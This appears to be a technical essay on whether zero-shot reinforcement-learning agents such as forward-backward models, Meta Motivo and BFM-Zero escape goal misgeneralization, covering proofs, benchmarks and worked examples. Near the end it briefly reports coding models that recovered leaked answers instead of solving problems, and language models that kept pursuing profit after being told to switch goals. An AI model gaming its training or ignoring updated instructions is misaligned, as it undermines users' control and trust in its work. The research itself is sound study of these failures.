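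Part of the difficulty is that training averages over levels, so an agent loses little reward by neglecting a rare kind of level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead study training that minimizes worst-case *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. A rare level where the coin isn't at the wall then matters as much as any other. They prove that goal misgeneralization, as they formalize it, is impossible when an agent approximately minimizes its worst-case expected regret. In their grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels did misgeneralize. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

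FB training also minimizes an average over task vectors, so an FB agent might neglect rare tasks too. This is only an analogy. The coin and maze experiments support the idea that varied experience can stop an agent from relying on a proxy, but none of them tested an agent trained without a task reward.

### Benchmark scores

Touati and colleagues tested directly whether one agent can serve many rewards. They used 13 tasks from a standard test suite, the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. They trained on three existing datasets, each collected by a different exploration method, and repeated every test with ten training runs. For comparison, they trained an ordinary agent on the same data with the TD3 algorithm.

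The FB agent reached 85% of TD3's score on one of the three datasets, which is the paper's headline figure, and averaged 81% over all three. These percentages are relative to what the data allowed, so they don't show that the agent did each task well in absolute terms. On one dataset, for example, TD3 itself did poorly on every task with the four-legged robot.

The cheetah tasks are the most direct evidence on whether the user sets the goal. They included running forwards and running backwards, and the FB agent performed well on this group. An agent that always ran forwards would have failed half of them. The same trained networks therefore produced opposite behaviour when the reward changed, which is what should happen if the user sets the goal.

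The missing 15 to 19% is harder to interpret, because the score alone doesn't show whether an agent pursued the right goal poorly or pursued a slightly different goal well. Touati and colleagues also describe their experiments as small-scale. All the environments were deterministic, and the agents were tested in the same environments they were trained in, whereas the CoinRun agent failed only after its environment changed.

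### Humanoid controllers

Later agents apply the method to bodies that are much harder to control. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, an FB agent that controls a simulated human body. At each step it reads 358 numbers describing the body and outputs 69 to move the joints. A user can give it a reward, a pose to reach or a recorded movement to imitate. The researchers tested it on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 movements held out from training, and compared it with specialists trained separately for each one.

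| Test | Specialists | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 45 rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Held-out movements followed | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On the reward tasks, the smaller model achieved 61% of the specialists' performance and the larger one 72%. Tirinzoni and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each reward and pose specialist but averaged over runs for the smaller model, which somewhat disadvantages the smaller model in the comparison. The smaller model needed about 12 seconds to process a new reward and act for 300 steps. A planning method with access to the simulator scored about 18% higher but took at least 30 minutes.

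Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to watch clips of the smaller model and the specialists. The viewers judged that both solved the reward tasks about equally often, although the specialists had collected much more reward. This suggests that much of the model's shortfall came from doing the right thing less efficiently rather than doing something else. The viewers found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of the reward comparisons and the specialist more human-like in 4%. Meta Motivo's training had favoured movement that resembled recorded human motion, so the user's reward was not the only influence on its behaviour.

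In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints under the agent's control. They trained one model in simulation and used it on the robot without retraining. Rewards for speed, wrist height and pelvis height made the robot walk, raise its arms, crouch and sit. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When they had it hold a pose and then pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to the pose without a change to its task vector. The tests on the robot were qualitative and covered a few selected tasks.

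Li and colleagues took their measurements in simulation. The version suitable for the real robot scored 221.9 on reward tasks, about 26% below an idealized version that had complete information about the robot's body and trained without random variation in the physics. A few attempts at one of the movement rewards did very poorly. They suspect that this was partly due to the random sample of states from which the agent infers the reward.

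BFM-Zero shows that even an agent described as reward-free may have fixed goals in training. Its policy learns to maximize a sum of three terms:

*F*·*z* + λ<sub>D</sub>*Q*<sub>D</sub> + λ<sub>R</sub>*Q*<sub>R</sub>.

The task vector's reward enters through *F*·*z*. *Q*<sub>D</sub> is the expected future reward for moving like a human, *Q*<sub>R</sub> is the expected future total of penalties for unsafe or physically implausible movement, and the two λs weight these two terms. The designers choose the penalties before training, and users cannot switch them off by supplying a different reward. The penalties are sensible for a machine that could damage itself, but a policy that maximizes the whole sum may not be optimal for the user's reward, and the claim that training contains no fixed goal is not strictly true of this agent.

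An agent trained for "any reward" is also limited to rewards based on what its designers chose to let it represent. According to *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), the function *B* in the G1 controller receives only the state of the robot's own body, so a user cannot reward the robot for moving a cube or opening a door. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to model objects and contacts, so users can reward object positions too.

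### What follows if the conditions hold

If *F* and *B* are exact, the task vector fully captures the user's reward, and the agent acts in the environment where it trained, then no other policy could collect more of the supplied reward. The agent therefore cannot be sacrificing that reward to pursue a proxy. It can still do harm if the user wrote the wrong reward, but that is not goal misgeneralization.

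This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary agent's because it covers every reward, not just one, but it is no stronger for new environments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes changes in the reward from changes in how the environment responds to actions, and the optimality theorem covers only changes in the reward.

Whether zero-shot training removes goal misgeneralization in practice therefore depends on conditions that critics can dispute:

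- The learned features can express the reward that the user has in mind.
- The agent has practised on tasks close enough to the user's, without other training pressures that override the request.
- The agent infers the right task vector from the reward or examples it receives.
- The environment in use matches the one in training.

Tirinzoni and colleagues write that when features are limited and the data cover too little, FB agents tend to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on the tasks people care about.

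## The case that the failure moves to other parts of the agent

A zero-shot agent acts on its own reconstruction of the reward that its user supplied. The opposing view is that training can leave this reconstruction ambiguous, just as it left the CoinRun agent's goal ambiguous, and that the agent can then resolve the ambiguity wrongly. Nobody appears to have published the argument in this general form, but existing work supports most of its steps.

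Suppose a zero-shot agent trains on records of CoinRun levels in which the coin is always at the far wall. Its features have to describe states well enough to predict where different policies lead, and in these records a feature that responds to the wall predicts this as well as one that responds to the coin. If the agent learns the wall feature and a user later rewards touching the coin, the resulting task vector will mean "be at the wall". This makes no difference on the training levels, but on a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, the agent will run past the coin to the wall even though the user supplied the right reward.

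*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The definition is for an agent with one goal, but it extends naturally to a zero-shot agent, which has to learn a rule for turning any supplied reward into an internal one. Many such rules may agree on all the training data but differ elsewhere.

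The agent also cannot represent the possibility that its rule is wrong. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the standard framework assumes the reward is fully known at test time. Maximizing the reconstructed reward, for example by going to the state where it is highest and staying there, is optimal only if the reward is known with certainty. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could instead track all the functions that fit its training data and defer to humans when those functions disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it waits for all the functions to agree, and may depend heavily on its prior if it averages over them.

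### Whether a wrong internal reward is a wrong goal

An agent that runs efficiently towards the wrong place in a changed environment has misgeneralized its goal, by Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task. They provisionally take this to mean that someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a different prompt or a little more training.

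They illustrate the definition with a flight-booking assistant that works much like the last steps of a zero-shot agent. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any part of the journey is at night. It learns the weights from the past choices of its user, Alice, who strongly prefers non-stop flights and also likes cheap daytime ones. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once took a non-stop night flight costing 7 instead of a one-stop night flight costing 4. Her true weights explain this choice, since they give the flights scores of −10 and −12. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also explain it, with scores of 9 and 1, and they fit her other recorded choices equally well. An assistant that learns the second set prefers expensive night flights, and in the test it books the worst flight available.

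Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because changing the assistant's weights could fix it. They say the assistant lacks the capability to pick the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that and no choice of weights would make it do so. They do not discuss zero-shot agents, but the weights correspond closely to a task vector, and the three flight features to learned features. On that reading, a wrong task vector can cause goal misgeneralization, while a missing feature causes a capability failure.

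However, an agent with a missing feature can look just as purposeful. Suppose an environment has 1,000 equally common states and the agent has a single feature, which is 1 at state A, 2 at state B and 0 everywhere else. The user assigns a reward of 1 to A and 0 to every other state. The weight that fits this reward best is 0.2, so the reconstructed reward is 0.2 at A and 0.4 at B. If the agent can reach both, it goes to B and stays there, where the user's reward is 0. Any positive weight makes B the best state, and any negative weight makes both A and B worse than the other states, so no task vector would make the agent settle at A.

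The two definitions classify this agent differently. The following table applies them to a zero-shot agent in a changed environment. The agent collects little of the user's reward in every row except the last, where it does well.

| What happens | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The features are adequate, but a wrong task vector makes the agent competently pursue another reward | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
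| A feature is missing, and the agent competently pursues another reward | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
| *F* is inaccurate, and the agent wanders or gets stuck | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| The reconstructed reward is inexact, but the best policy is the same | No failure | No failure |

A defender of zero-shot methods could describe the first two rows as approximation error, but they can also be goal misgeneralization, because the first term describes the cause of the failure and the second describes the resulting behaviour. In the example with states A and B, the mean squared difference between the supplied and reconstructed rewards is only 0.0008, but a small average error is not very reassuring if the agent then spends all its time at the one state where the error matters most.

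Defenders have a better objection when only the reward is new. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a changed environment, so it excludes a zero-shot agent that fails in its training environment. One could reply that the task vector is an input to the policy, so a task vector unlike those the agent practised on is a new situation. That seems reasonable, but it stretches a definition written for agents with one fixed reward.

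The boundary between goals and capabilities is also less clear in these agents. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward. An FB agent uses the single function *B* for both. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this is a capability, but an agent that does it better is also less likely to choose a bad target, so the same improvement reduces both capability failures and goal failures.

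For a zero-shot agent, the standard in Shah and colleagues at least suggests a practical test. After a failure, researchers can keep the networks fixed and search for a task vector that produces the intended behaviour. If they find one, the agent had the ability but received the wrong internal goal. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* uses a similar search for a different purpose, looking for a better task vector at test time without changing the trained agent. Its method avoids vectors whose estimated value is high only because the agent is extrapolating beyond its data, and favours ones that lead to states the data cover. The paper reports that this reduces errors, which suggests that some of the original failures came from the choice of task vector. Goal misgeneralization would also require that the agent had been competently pursuing another goal, which this result does not establish.

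### Better planning towards the wrong reward

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. PlaNet, an existing agent with this structure, generates many possible action sequences, uses the first model to predict where each would lead, and uses the second to score the results. A better model of the environment should make such an agent more competent. But if its reward model is systematically biased, they argue, this improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

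The same could happen to a zero-shot agent. In the example with states A and B, an agent with a poor *F* might wander and sometimes pass through A, while one with a perfect *F* would go straight to B and never collect the user's reward. If B were harmful to the user, the better-trained agent would do more harm. This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's result that, for fixed features, a fully trained *F* makes the agent optimal for the reconstructed reward.

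But the comparison is imperfect because an FB agent learns *F* and *B* together, so training that improves its predictions may also improve its features and bring the reconstructed reward closer to the supplied one. The warning applies only to errors in the reward that survive better training, as they might if the coin and the wall always appear together in the training records. The warning is also a thought experiment, and Ngo and colleagues do not measure how often the effect occurs.

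They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of the misleading correlations between rewards and features of the environment. Some correlations that hold across most tasks might remain. They give the example that many real tasks require acquiring resources.

### Agents told only some of their goals

*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the general argument. It studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of goal was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest an explanation they call *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment may act as a second goal input that nobody designed. They tried to identify which features led agents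 to pursue one goal over another.

This matters because a goal input was supposed to put the user in control. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with an input for some goals can still acquire others. It does not show that agents disregard complete instructions, because the goals it tested were underspecified. A zero-shot agent has a far richer goal input, but any part of the user's reward that the task vector omits is also left unspecified, like the goals that Dorn and colleagues left implicit.

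*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* re-examined the maze agents that had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They attributed the behaviour to agents detecting the goal object through one colour channel of the image, and described the choice of channel as arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

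Arbitrary preferences may still have a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in mazes. Twelve had a single goal object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Training had not determined these choices.

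To check for consistency, Brown and Young assigned each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores gave the predicted chance that the agent would choose one object over the other. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted on some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did. In agents that trained on two goals, a preference from the first stage often survived the second, even if the second goal lacked the preferred feature. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the sequence of training goals alone.

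"Inexplicable" may therefore mean that nobody had yet found the explanation. If so, designers could anticipate some of the unintended goals. But the agents had consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training, and the designers had not selected those preferences. This counts against the idea that an agent behaves incoherently in situations its training did not cover. None of these was a zero-shot agent, so it remains unclear how far a task vector would override such preferences.

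### Language models that received their task in a prompt

Language models are another comparison, since a user can give them a new task in words without retraining them. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, on simple arithmetic expressions. The prompt described a computer system that asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the answer once it knows them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns, but the test expressions had between zero and three.

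Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it tended to ask a redundant question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6, then correctly answered 8 after the user replied "6". Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The ten examples fit both that goal and the intended one, but the written instruction fit only the latter.

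Gopher received its task at test time, every example was correct, and it could do the arithmetic, yet it pursued something else. Critics expect the same pattern in a zero-shot agent with ambiguous labels. The definition in Shah and colleagues does not require an internal goal, so anyone who objects that Gopher was only continuing a pattern in the text is disputing the definition. A more serious limitation is that Gopher was trained to predict text, not to maximize a range of rewards, so its failure is weak evidence about how well that kind of training works.

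Gopher is also long out of date, and newer models largely have the opposite habit. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that language models can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested whether models from 2025 would follow a change of task. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund, with instructions to maximize profit for 15 steps and then new instructions to minimize emissions for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

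Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed to switch goals had missed the change or had noticed it but followed the earlier context. The models could still see their own previous actions, which were evidence for the old goal, alongside the instruction to pursue the new one. The failure was far from general, since all the newer models kept to an unchanged goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to abandon it. Still, some capable models acted on a different goal from the one in their current instructions.

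An agent may pursue the wrong task because its training rewarded doing so, which is not goal misgeneralization. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to recover the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. It attributes this to training environments that leaked answers and so rewarded the shortcut.

### The missing direct test

Searches up to late 2026 found no CoinRun-style test of a zero-shot agent. Such a test would need what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, in which the true goal and the proxy rarely lead to different behaviour in training but usually do in deployment. Researchers could train an FB agent on records of levels with the coin at the wall, supply a reward for touching the coin, and run the agent on levels with the coin elsewhere. If it competently ran to the wall, they could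 check whether the reconstructed reward favoured the wall, and then search for a task vector that sent the agent to the coin. They could also repeat the training with a few moved coins in the records and check whether the effect disappeared as quickly as it did for ordinary agents.

Grigsby and colleagues come closest with ColorGrid, a navigation task that hides both the reward and part of the environment from the agent. Each cell of a grid gives a different reward. The agent sees a scrambled label instead of its true cell, so its apparent position jumps whenever it changes cells. It has to work out which cell gives the most reward and how its movements change what it observes. An episode lasts 60 steps on a 5 × 5 grid and 80 steps on a 9 × 9 grid. A score of 1 means the agent collected as much reward as an ideal player that teleports to the best cell at the start and stays there.

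ColorGrid tests whether an agent can discover an unfamiliar task in unfamiliar surroundings, which is harder than anything in CoinRun. But it does not include a proxy that was reliable in training and then stopped working. An agent that got lost could also receive the same score as one that went straight to the wrong cell, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish a capability failure from goal misgeneralization.

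### The reply that these agents were not trained for every reward

Defenders can answer that existing agents, including those Touati and colleagues tested, fall well short of the field's aim, which *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) describes as optimal policies for all possible reward functions. If such an agent pursues the wrong reward, they can say that it had too little training on too few tasks, and that better training would fix the problem.

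Experiments with ordinary agents give this reply some support. In a grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. After training on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields in longer episodes even when the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. Shah and colleagues also found that placing CoinRun's coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere in a level.

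But no finite list of features can represent every reward exactly in a continuous environment, so no practical agent will have been trained for all rewards in the strict sense. If defenders dismiss every failure on that ground, their claim no longer applies to any agent that people can build. They could more usefully claim that failures become rarer as the features, data and practice tasks improve, and experiments could test that.

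Even this version has a problem, because the successful experiments varied the situations the agents trained in, while zero-shot training varies the rewards. If the coin is at the wall in every recorded level, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall can have the same value as each other in every state in the data. The agent could train on both, and on every other reward the data allows, without learning that the two differ.

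## Rewards the learned features cannot express

A zero-shot agent describes every state with a limited number of features, so it can confuse two rewards even when its training data contain the states that distinguish them. Representing every reward exactly takes about as many features as the environment has states. People disagree about how much this limit matters for the rewards that anyone wants.

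### The part of a reward that the agent uses

An agent can represent any reward that is a weighted sum of its features, and the set of these sums is called the *span* of the features. A supplied reward outside the span is the sum of the reconstructed reward, which the agent optimizes, and a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with every feature, so it adds nothing to the average that defines the task vector. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats a reward consisting only of such a remainder as zero. If two users' rewards differ only in the remainder, they produce the same task vector and the same behaviour, even when the difference is large.

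Touati and Ollivier also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. Suppose *B* is fixed, the data cover the whole environment, and training has found the best *F* for every task vector. The agent's total reward then falls short of the optimum by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference, in any state, between the supplied and reconstructed rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a highest possible total of 100, the agent loses at most 2 if the two rewards never differ by more than 0.01. If they differ by 0.5 in even one state, the agent could lose all 100 without violating the bound.

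### A coin and a level end that share a feature

Suppose an agent has one feature, which is 1 at the coin, 1 at the end of the level and 0 everywhere else. The user gives a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the end. If the coin and the end are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight *w* minimizes (1 − *w*)² + (0 − *w*)², which gives *w* = 0.5. The reconstructed reward is therefore 0.5 at both places.

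The agent now starts on a level where the end is two steps ahead and the coin is five steps behind. The episode finishes when the agent reaches either one, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Destination | User's reward | Reconstructed reward | Value that the agent computes | True discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level end, 2 steps away | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 | 0 |
| Coin, 5 steps away | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.295 | 0.590 |

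The agent takes the shortest path to the end and earns nothing. It has computed everything correctly, but for the wrong reward.

The user's reward, which is 1 at the coin and 0 at the end, is the sum of two parts. The agent keeps the part that gives 0.5 to both places. It loses the part that gives 0.5 to the coin and −0.5 to the end, which contains the whole difference between them. If a second user rewarded only the end, the agent would again keep only the 0.5 at both places, so it would respond identically to two opposite requests.

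More labelled data cannot fix this. If 90% of the rewarded and unrewarded examples at these two places came from the coin, the weight would rise to 0.9, and the values would be 0.729 for the end and 0.531 for the coin. Any positive weight multiplies both values equally, so the nearer place always has the higher value. A negative weight makes the agent avoid both, and a weight of zero makes it indifferent. The only fix is to train the agent again so that it learns a feature that differs between the coin and the end.

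The error is also easy to miss, because on a level where the coin is closer than the end, the agent goes to the coin under the same reconstructed reward and passes the test.

Touati and Ollivier observed a milder version of this in a four-room grid maze, where the agent earned a reward only on the exact target square. With 75 features, the agent's computed values peaked sharply around the target. With 25, they were blurred over the surrounding squares, and the agent often crossed the maze competently but stopped right next to the target, where it earned no reward. This happened in the same maze where it had trained.

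They expect this kind of blurring whenever *d*, the number of features, is small. With few features, the best approximation of the successor measure keeps large-scale structure, such as which room a square is in, and drops local detail. An agent with too few features should therefore handle "go to the kitchen" better than "stand on this tile".

### How many features an exact representation needs

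Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs at least one dimension per state-action pair. Their proof covers finite environments where every pair has nonzero probability in the data and rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. The representation must match the successor measure of every policy π<sub>*z*</sub>, a measure that they define to include the current state and action.

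The proof relies on *rank*, the largest number of rows in a table such that none is a combination of the others. For any one policy, the successor measure is a square table with a row and a column for each state-action pair. Subtracting the discounted value expected at the next step from the current value gives the immediate reward, so two different rewards always produce different values. The table's rank therefore equals the number of pairs. The product of *F* and *B*, however, reduces every reward to *d* numbers, so its rank is at most *d*. It can match the full table only if *d* is at least the number of pairs.

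A grid of 100 × 100 squares with five actions, for example, would need 50,000 dimensions to express every reward function, or 10,000 if rewards depended only on the square. In a continuous environment, a larger neural network doesn't solve the problem, because its output is still a finite list of numbers.

If *d* is smaller than the number of pairs, some rewards produce a task vector of exactly zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every action, whatever the true values are. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large, because such a reward can be multiplied by any number. In the coin example, a reward of 1 at the coin and −1 at the end produces a zero task vector. The true value of going to the coin is 0.590, but the agent predicts 0. If the rewards are 1,000 and −1,000, the error is 590.

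The error can be arbitrarily large, but the true values grow in the same proportion. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the units but not which policy is best. The result matters because some rewards are invisible to the agent at any scale.

An agent can also choose well without predicting values exactly. Touati and Ollivier prove a version of their optimality theorem in which a separate function, the same for all actions, supplies part of the successor measure. The product of *F* and *B* then only needs to capture the differences between actions. In the hallway with three rooms, adding 1 to every room's reward changes no choice, so two features are enough to pick the best room, while predicting exact values takes three. The reduction is small in larger environments. By the same counting argument, an agent with five actions still needs at least four dimensions per state when rewards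 can depend on the action.

### Training as a separate obstacle

It is not known whether FB training finds the exact solution, even with enough dimensions. The usual proof of convergence requires each update to bring any two candidate solutions closer together, and Zheng and colleagues give a counterexample. Rotating the outputs of any *F* and *B* in the same way leaves their inner products unchanged, so the original and rotated versions predict the same future visits and count as zero distance apart. But each policy depends on the inner product of *F* with *z*, which is not rotated, so the two versions may choose different actions, and one update can then move them apart.

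They tested FB in an environment with three states and nine state-action pairs. They gave the agent nine dimensions, forced both tables to have full rank, and computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. FB still missed the exact solution, so neither too few features nor too little data can explain the failure.

The errors of Zheng and colleagues' variant, one-step FB, were at least 100,000 times smaller. The comparison favors one-step FB because the two methods have different targets, as they acknowledge. One-step FB only had to match one fixed table, for a policy that picks actions at random, which is an ordinary curve-fitting problem.

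Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with FB and five other methods on 46 tasks. One-step FB was best or within 5% of the best in five of the ten groups of tasks. In their abstract, they report a 24% average improvement without naming the method they are comparing it with. Against FB alone, they report an improvement by a factor of 1.4, which is the average of the ratios for the ten groups. Much of that improvement comes from two groups, the four-legged robot and a robot arm with which one-step FB scored 22 and FB scored 10 out of a possible 250. Without those two groups, the average ratio is about 1.2.

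On some tasks, the choice of features made more difference than removing the loop. When a simulated arm had to move a cube, FB succeeded in 2% of attempts and one-step FB in 3%. HILP, a method that learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps separate them, succeeded in 30%. One-step FB compresses each reward into 50 or 128 numbers, as FB did in the same tests, so it doesn't enlarge the span and has invisible rewards too.

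### Whether the missing rewards matter

Defenders can reply that an arbitrary error for some rewards is weak evidence about the rewards people use. The features cannot express almost any of the possible rewards. If each of the 50,000 pairs in the grid had an independent random reward, an agent with 50 features would capture on average about 0.1% of the variance in reward. But the rewards people ask for tend to have structure, and features that capture this structure may be enough.

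Touati and Ollivier support this with a proof about grids whose opposite edges connect. Two features each for the horizontal and vertical directions are enough for an optimal route to every square, so four are enough for the 100 × 100 grid. On the ring of 60 positions described earlier, the sine and cosine capture only about 3% of the mean square of a reward for reaching one position, but the agent still takes the shortest route there.

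But this only works for requests that suit the features. Suppose the user asks the agent on the ring to go to the nearer of two charging points on opposite sides. The sine and cosine at one point are the negatives of those at the other, so they cancel and the task vector is zero. This gives the agent no reason to move in any direction. The request is ordinary, but features that worked perfectly for single targets cannot express it. An agent with more features can handle it, as Touati and Ollivier's agents did when they headed for the nearer of two targets in a maze.

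In their experiments, success at reaching targets rose steadily as they added features, and the best setting matched an agent trained specifically to reach targets. About 100 features were enough for the agent to reach positions in Ms. Pacman from the raw screen image. But they built *B* from the character's position alone, so the agent could represent rewards for being in particular places but not for anything else on the screen. Touati and Ollivier recommend restricting *B* this way when designers know which aspects of the state will matter, since planning for all possible rewards may take too much exploration and too many features. The restriction improves performance on the expected tasks, but it rules out the others before training starts.

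Adding features also has a cost, because the agent then needs more labelled states to estimate the task vector accurately.

### Which features are enough

Defenders can also point out that feature learning is improving. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much simpler training objective produces features as good as FB's. Their method, RLDP, learns features from which a network can predict the next state's features, given the action. These predictions extend five steps ahead and don't depend on any policy or reward.

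Prediction alone has an easy way out. If every state has the same features, the next state's features are trivial to predict. Standard precautions stopped the features from collapsing completely, but Jajoo and colleagues found that different states still became more and more alike during training, which shrinks the span. They therefore minimize

prediction error + λ × ‖average of φ(*s*)φ(*s*)<sup>T</sup> − *I*‖²,

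where *I* is the identity matrix. The second term is smallest when the features are uncorrelated with each other and equally large, and λ sets its weight. Even a weight of 0.01 improved scores significantly over no penalty, and a weight of 1 worked best.

They compared four sets of 512 features on 16 tasks, with four training runs each. One set came from an untrained network with random weights, and another came from PSM, which, like FB, learns features by predicting successor measures. The averages below come from their published task scores.

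| Source of the features | Two-legged walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Point mass | All 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 198 | 128 | 171 | 183 | 170 |
| FB | 764 | 377 | 554 | 610 | 576 |
| PSM | 712 | 434 | 546 | 629 | 580 |
| RLDP | 624 | 436 | 613 | 671 | 586 |

The untrained features were as numerous as the learned ones but earned less than a third as much reward, so having many features isn't enough. The three learned sets scored almost the same overall but differed widely on single tasks, so a good average doesn't mean that an agent will do well on the particular reward a user brings. FB scored 977 and RLDP 493 when the walker had to do flips, but RLDP scored 733 and FB 567 when the four-legged robot had to jump. All three did badly at steering the point mass to the bottom right, scoring between 123 and 273, although they scored at least 890 for the top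 left. Jajoo and colleagues give no specialist's score for comparison, so it is unclear whether the features, the data or the policy caused each weak result.

These results also weaken the case for one-step FB. On the same four-legged robot and walker tasks, FB scored about twice as high here as in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The later tests used about ten times as many features and longer training, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but some of one-step FB's advantage may come from being compared with a weak version of FB.

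RLDP did better than the other methods on five of six tasks where the data covered little of the environment. This is useful evidence about robustness but little evidence about performance across a wide range of rewards, because the six tasks combined three simulated bodies with two datasets each, and each dataset came with its own standard reward. A broader test used the 45 humanoid rewards from the Meta Motivo experiments. RLDP was competitive overall, and on some tasks, such as raising the arms, it beat a reference agent that had learned its features while interacting with the simulator. On crawling and turning, all the methods did worse than that agent.

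Jajoo and colleagues also prove that an RLDP agent approaches the best possible policy as its training error goes to zero, provided the data cover the right states. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and does not establish whether a given user's reward meets that condition.

The penalty on similar features makes the features different from one another, but it doesn't make any of them distinguish a coin from the end of a level. An agent could have 512 uncorrelated features that each take the same value in both places. Better features should make such failures rarer, as defenders claim, but none of these training objectives refers to the distinctions a future user will care about.

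Users can detect some of these failures before the agent acts by comparing the supplied and reconstructed rewards at each labelled state, although the labels can't add a missing feature. In the coin example, the supplied reward is 1 at the coin and 0 at the end, but the reconstructed reward is 0.5 at both. The average difference is a poor guide, as the ring shows, so users should check which states have the highest reconstructed reward. If the check fails, Touati and Ollivier suggest learning a correction to the agent's values from real rewards. This can restore the missing distinction, but it requires further training on the task, which zero-shot agents were meant to avoid.

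## The training distribution over tasks

A zero-shot agent may have all the features needed to express a reward but little practice with rewards of that kind. No agent can practise on every reward, so its designers have to choose a task prior, the distribution of rewards or task vectors from which its practice tasks are drawn. If this choice strongly affects what the agent later pursues, "trained for every reward" is misleading.

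### Where designers choose the tasks

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* divides training methods by whether they maximize any reward. A *reward-free* method learns to predict where policies lead without optimizing a policy for any reward. A *pseudo reward-free* method trains on random rewards that carry no information about the user's tasks, on the assumption that a diverse enough sample will cover those tasks. FB is pseudo reward-free because each task vector it trains on represents a made-up reward.

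Reward-free methods don't require designers to choose training rewards, but designers still choose which policies the methods learn about. PSM, for example, learns about a sampled family of policies and has to search for a good policy when given a reward function.

Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem requires an exact solution for every task vector, so in theory designers can use any sampling distribution that covers the whole sphere. With limited training, how often they sample each region also matters. Touati and colleagues used 50-dimensional vectors. If designers draw such vectors uniformly from a sphere, fewer than one in 10,000 will point within 60 degrees of any particular vector. The networks can generalize from more distant vectors, but the agent gets little direct practice on any one task.

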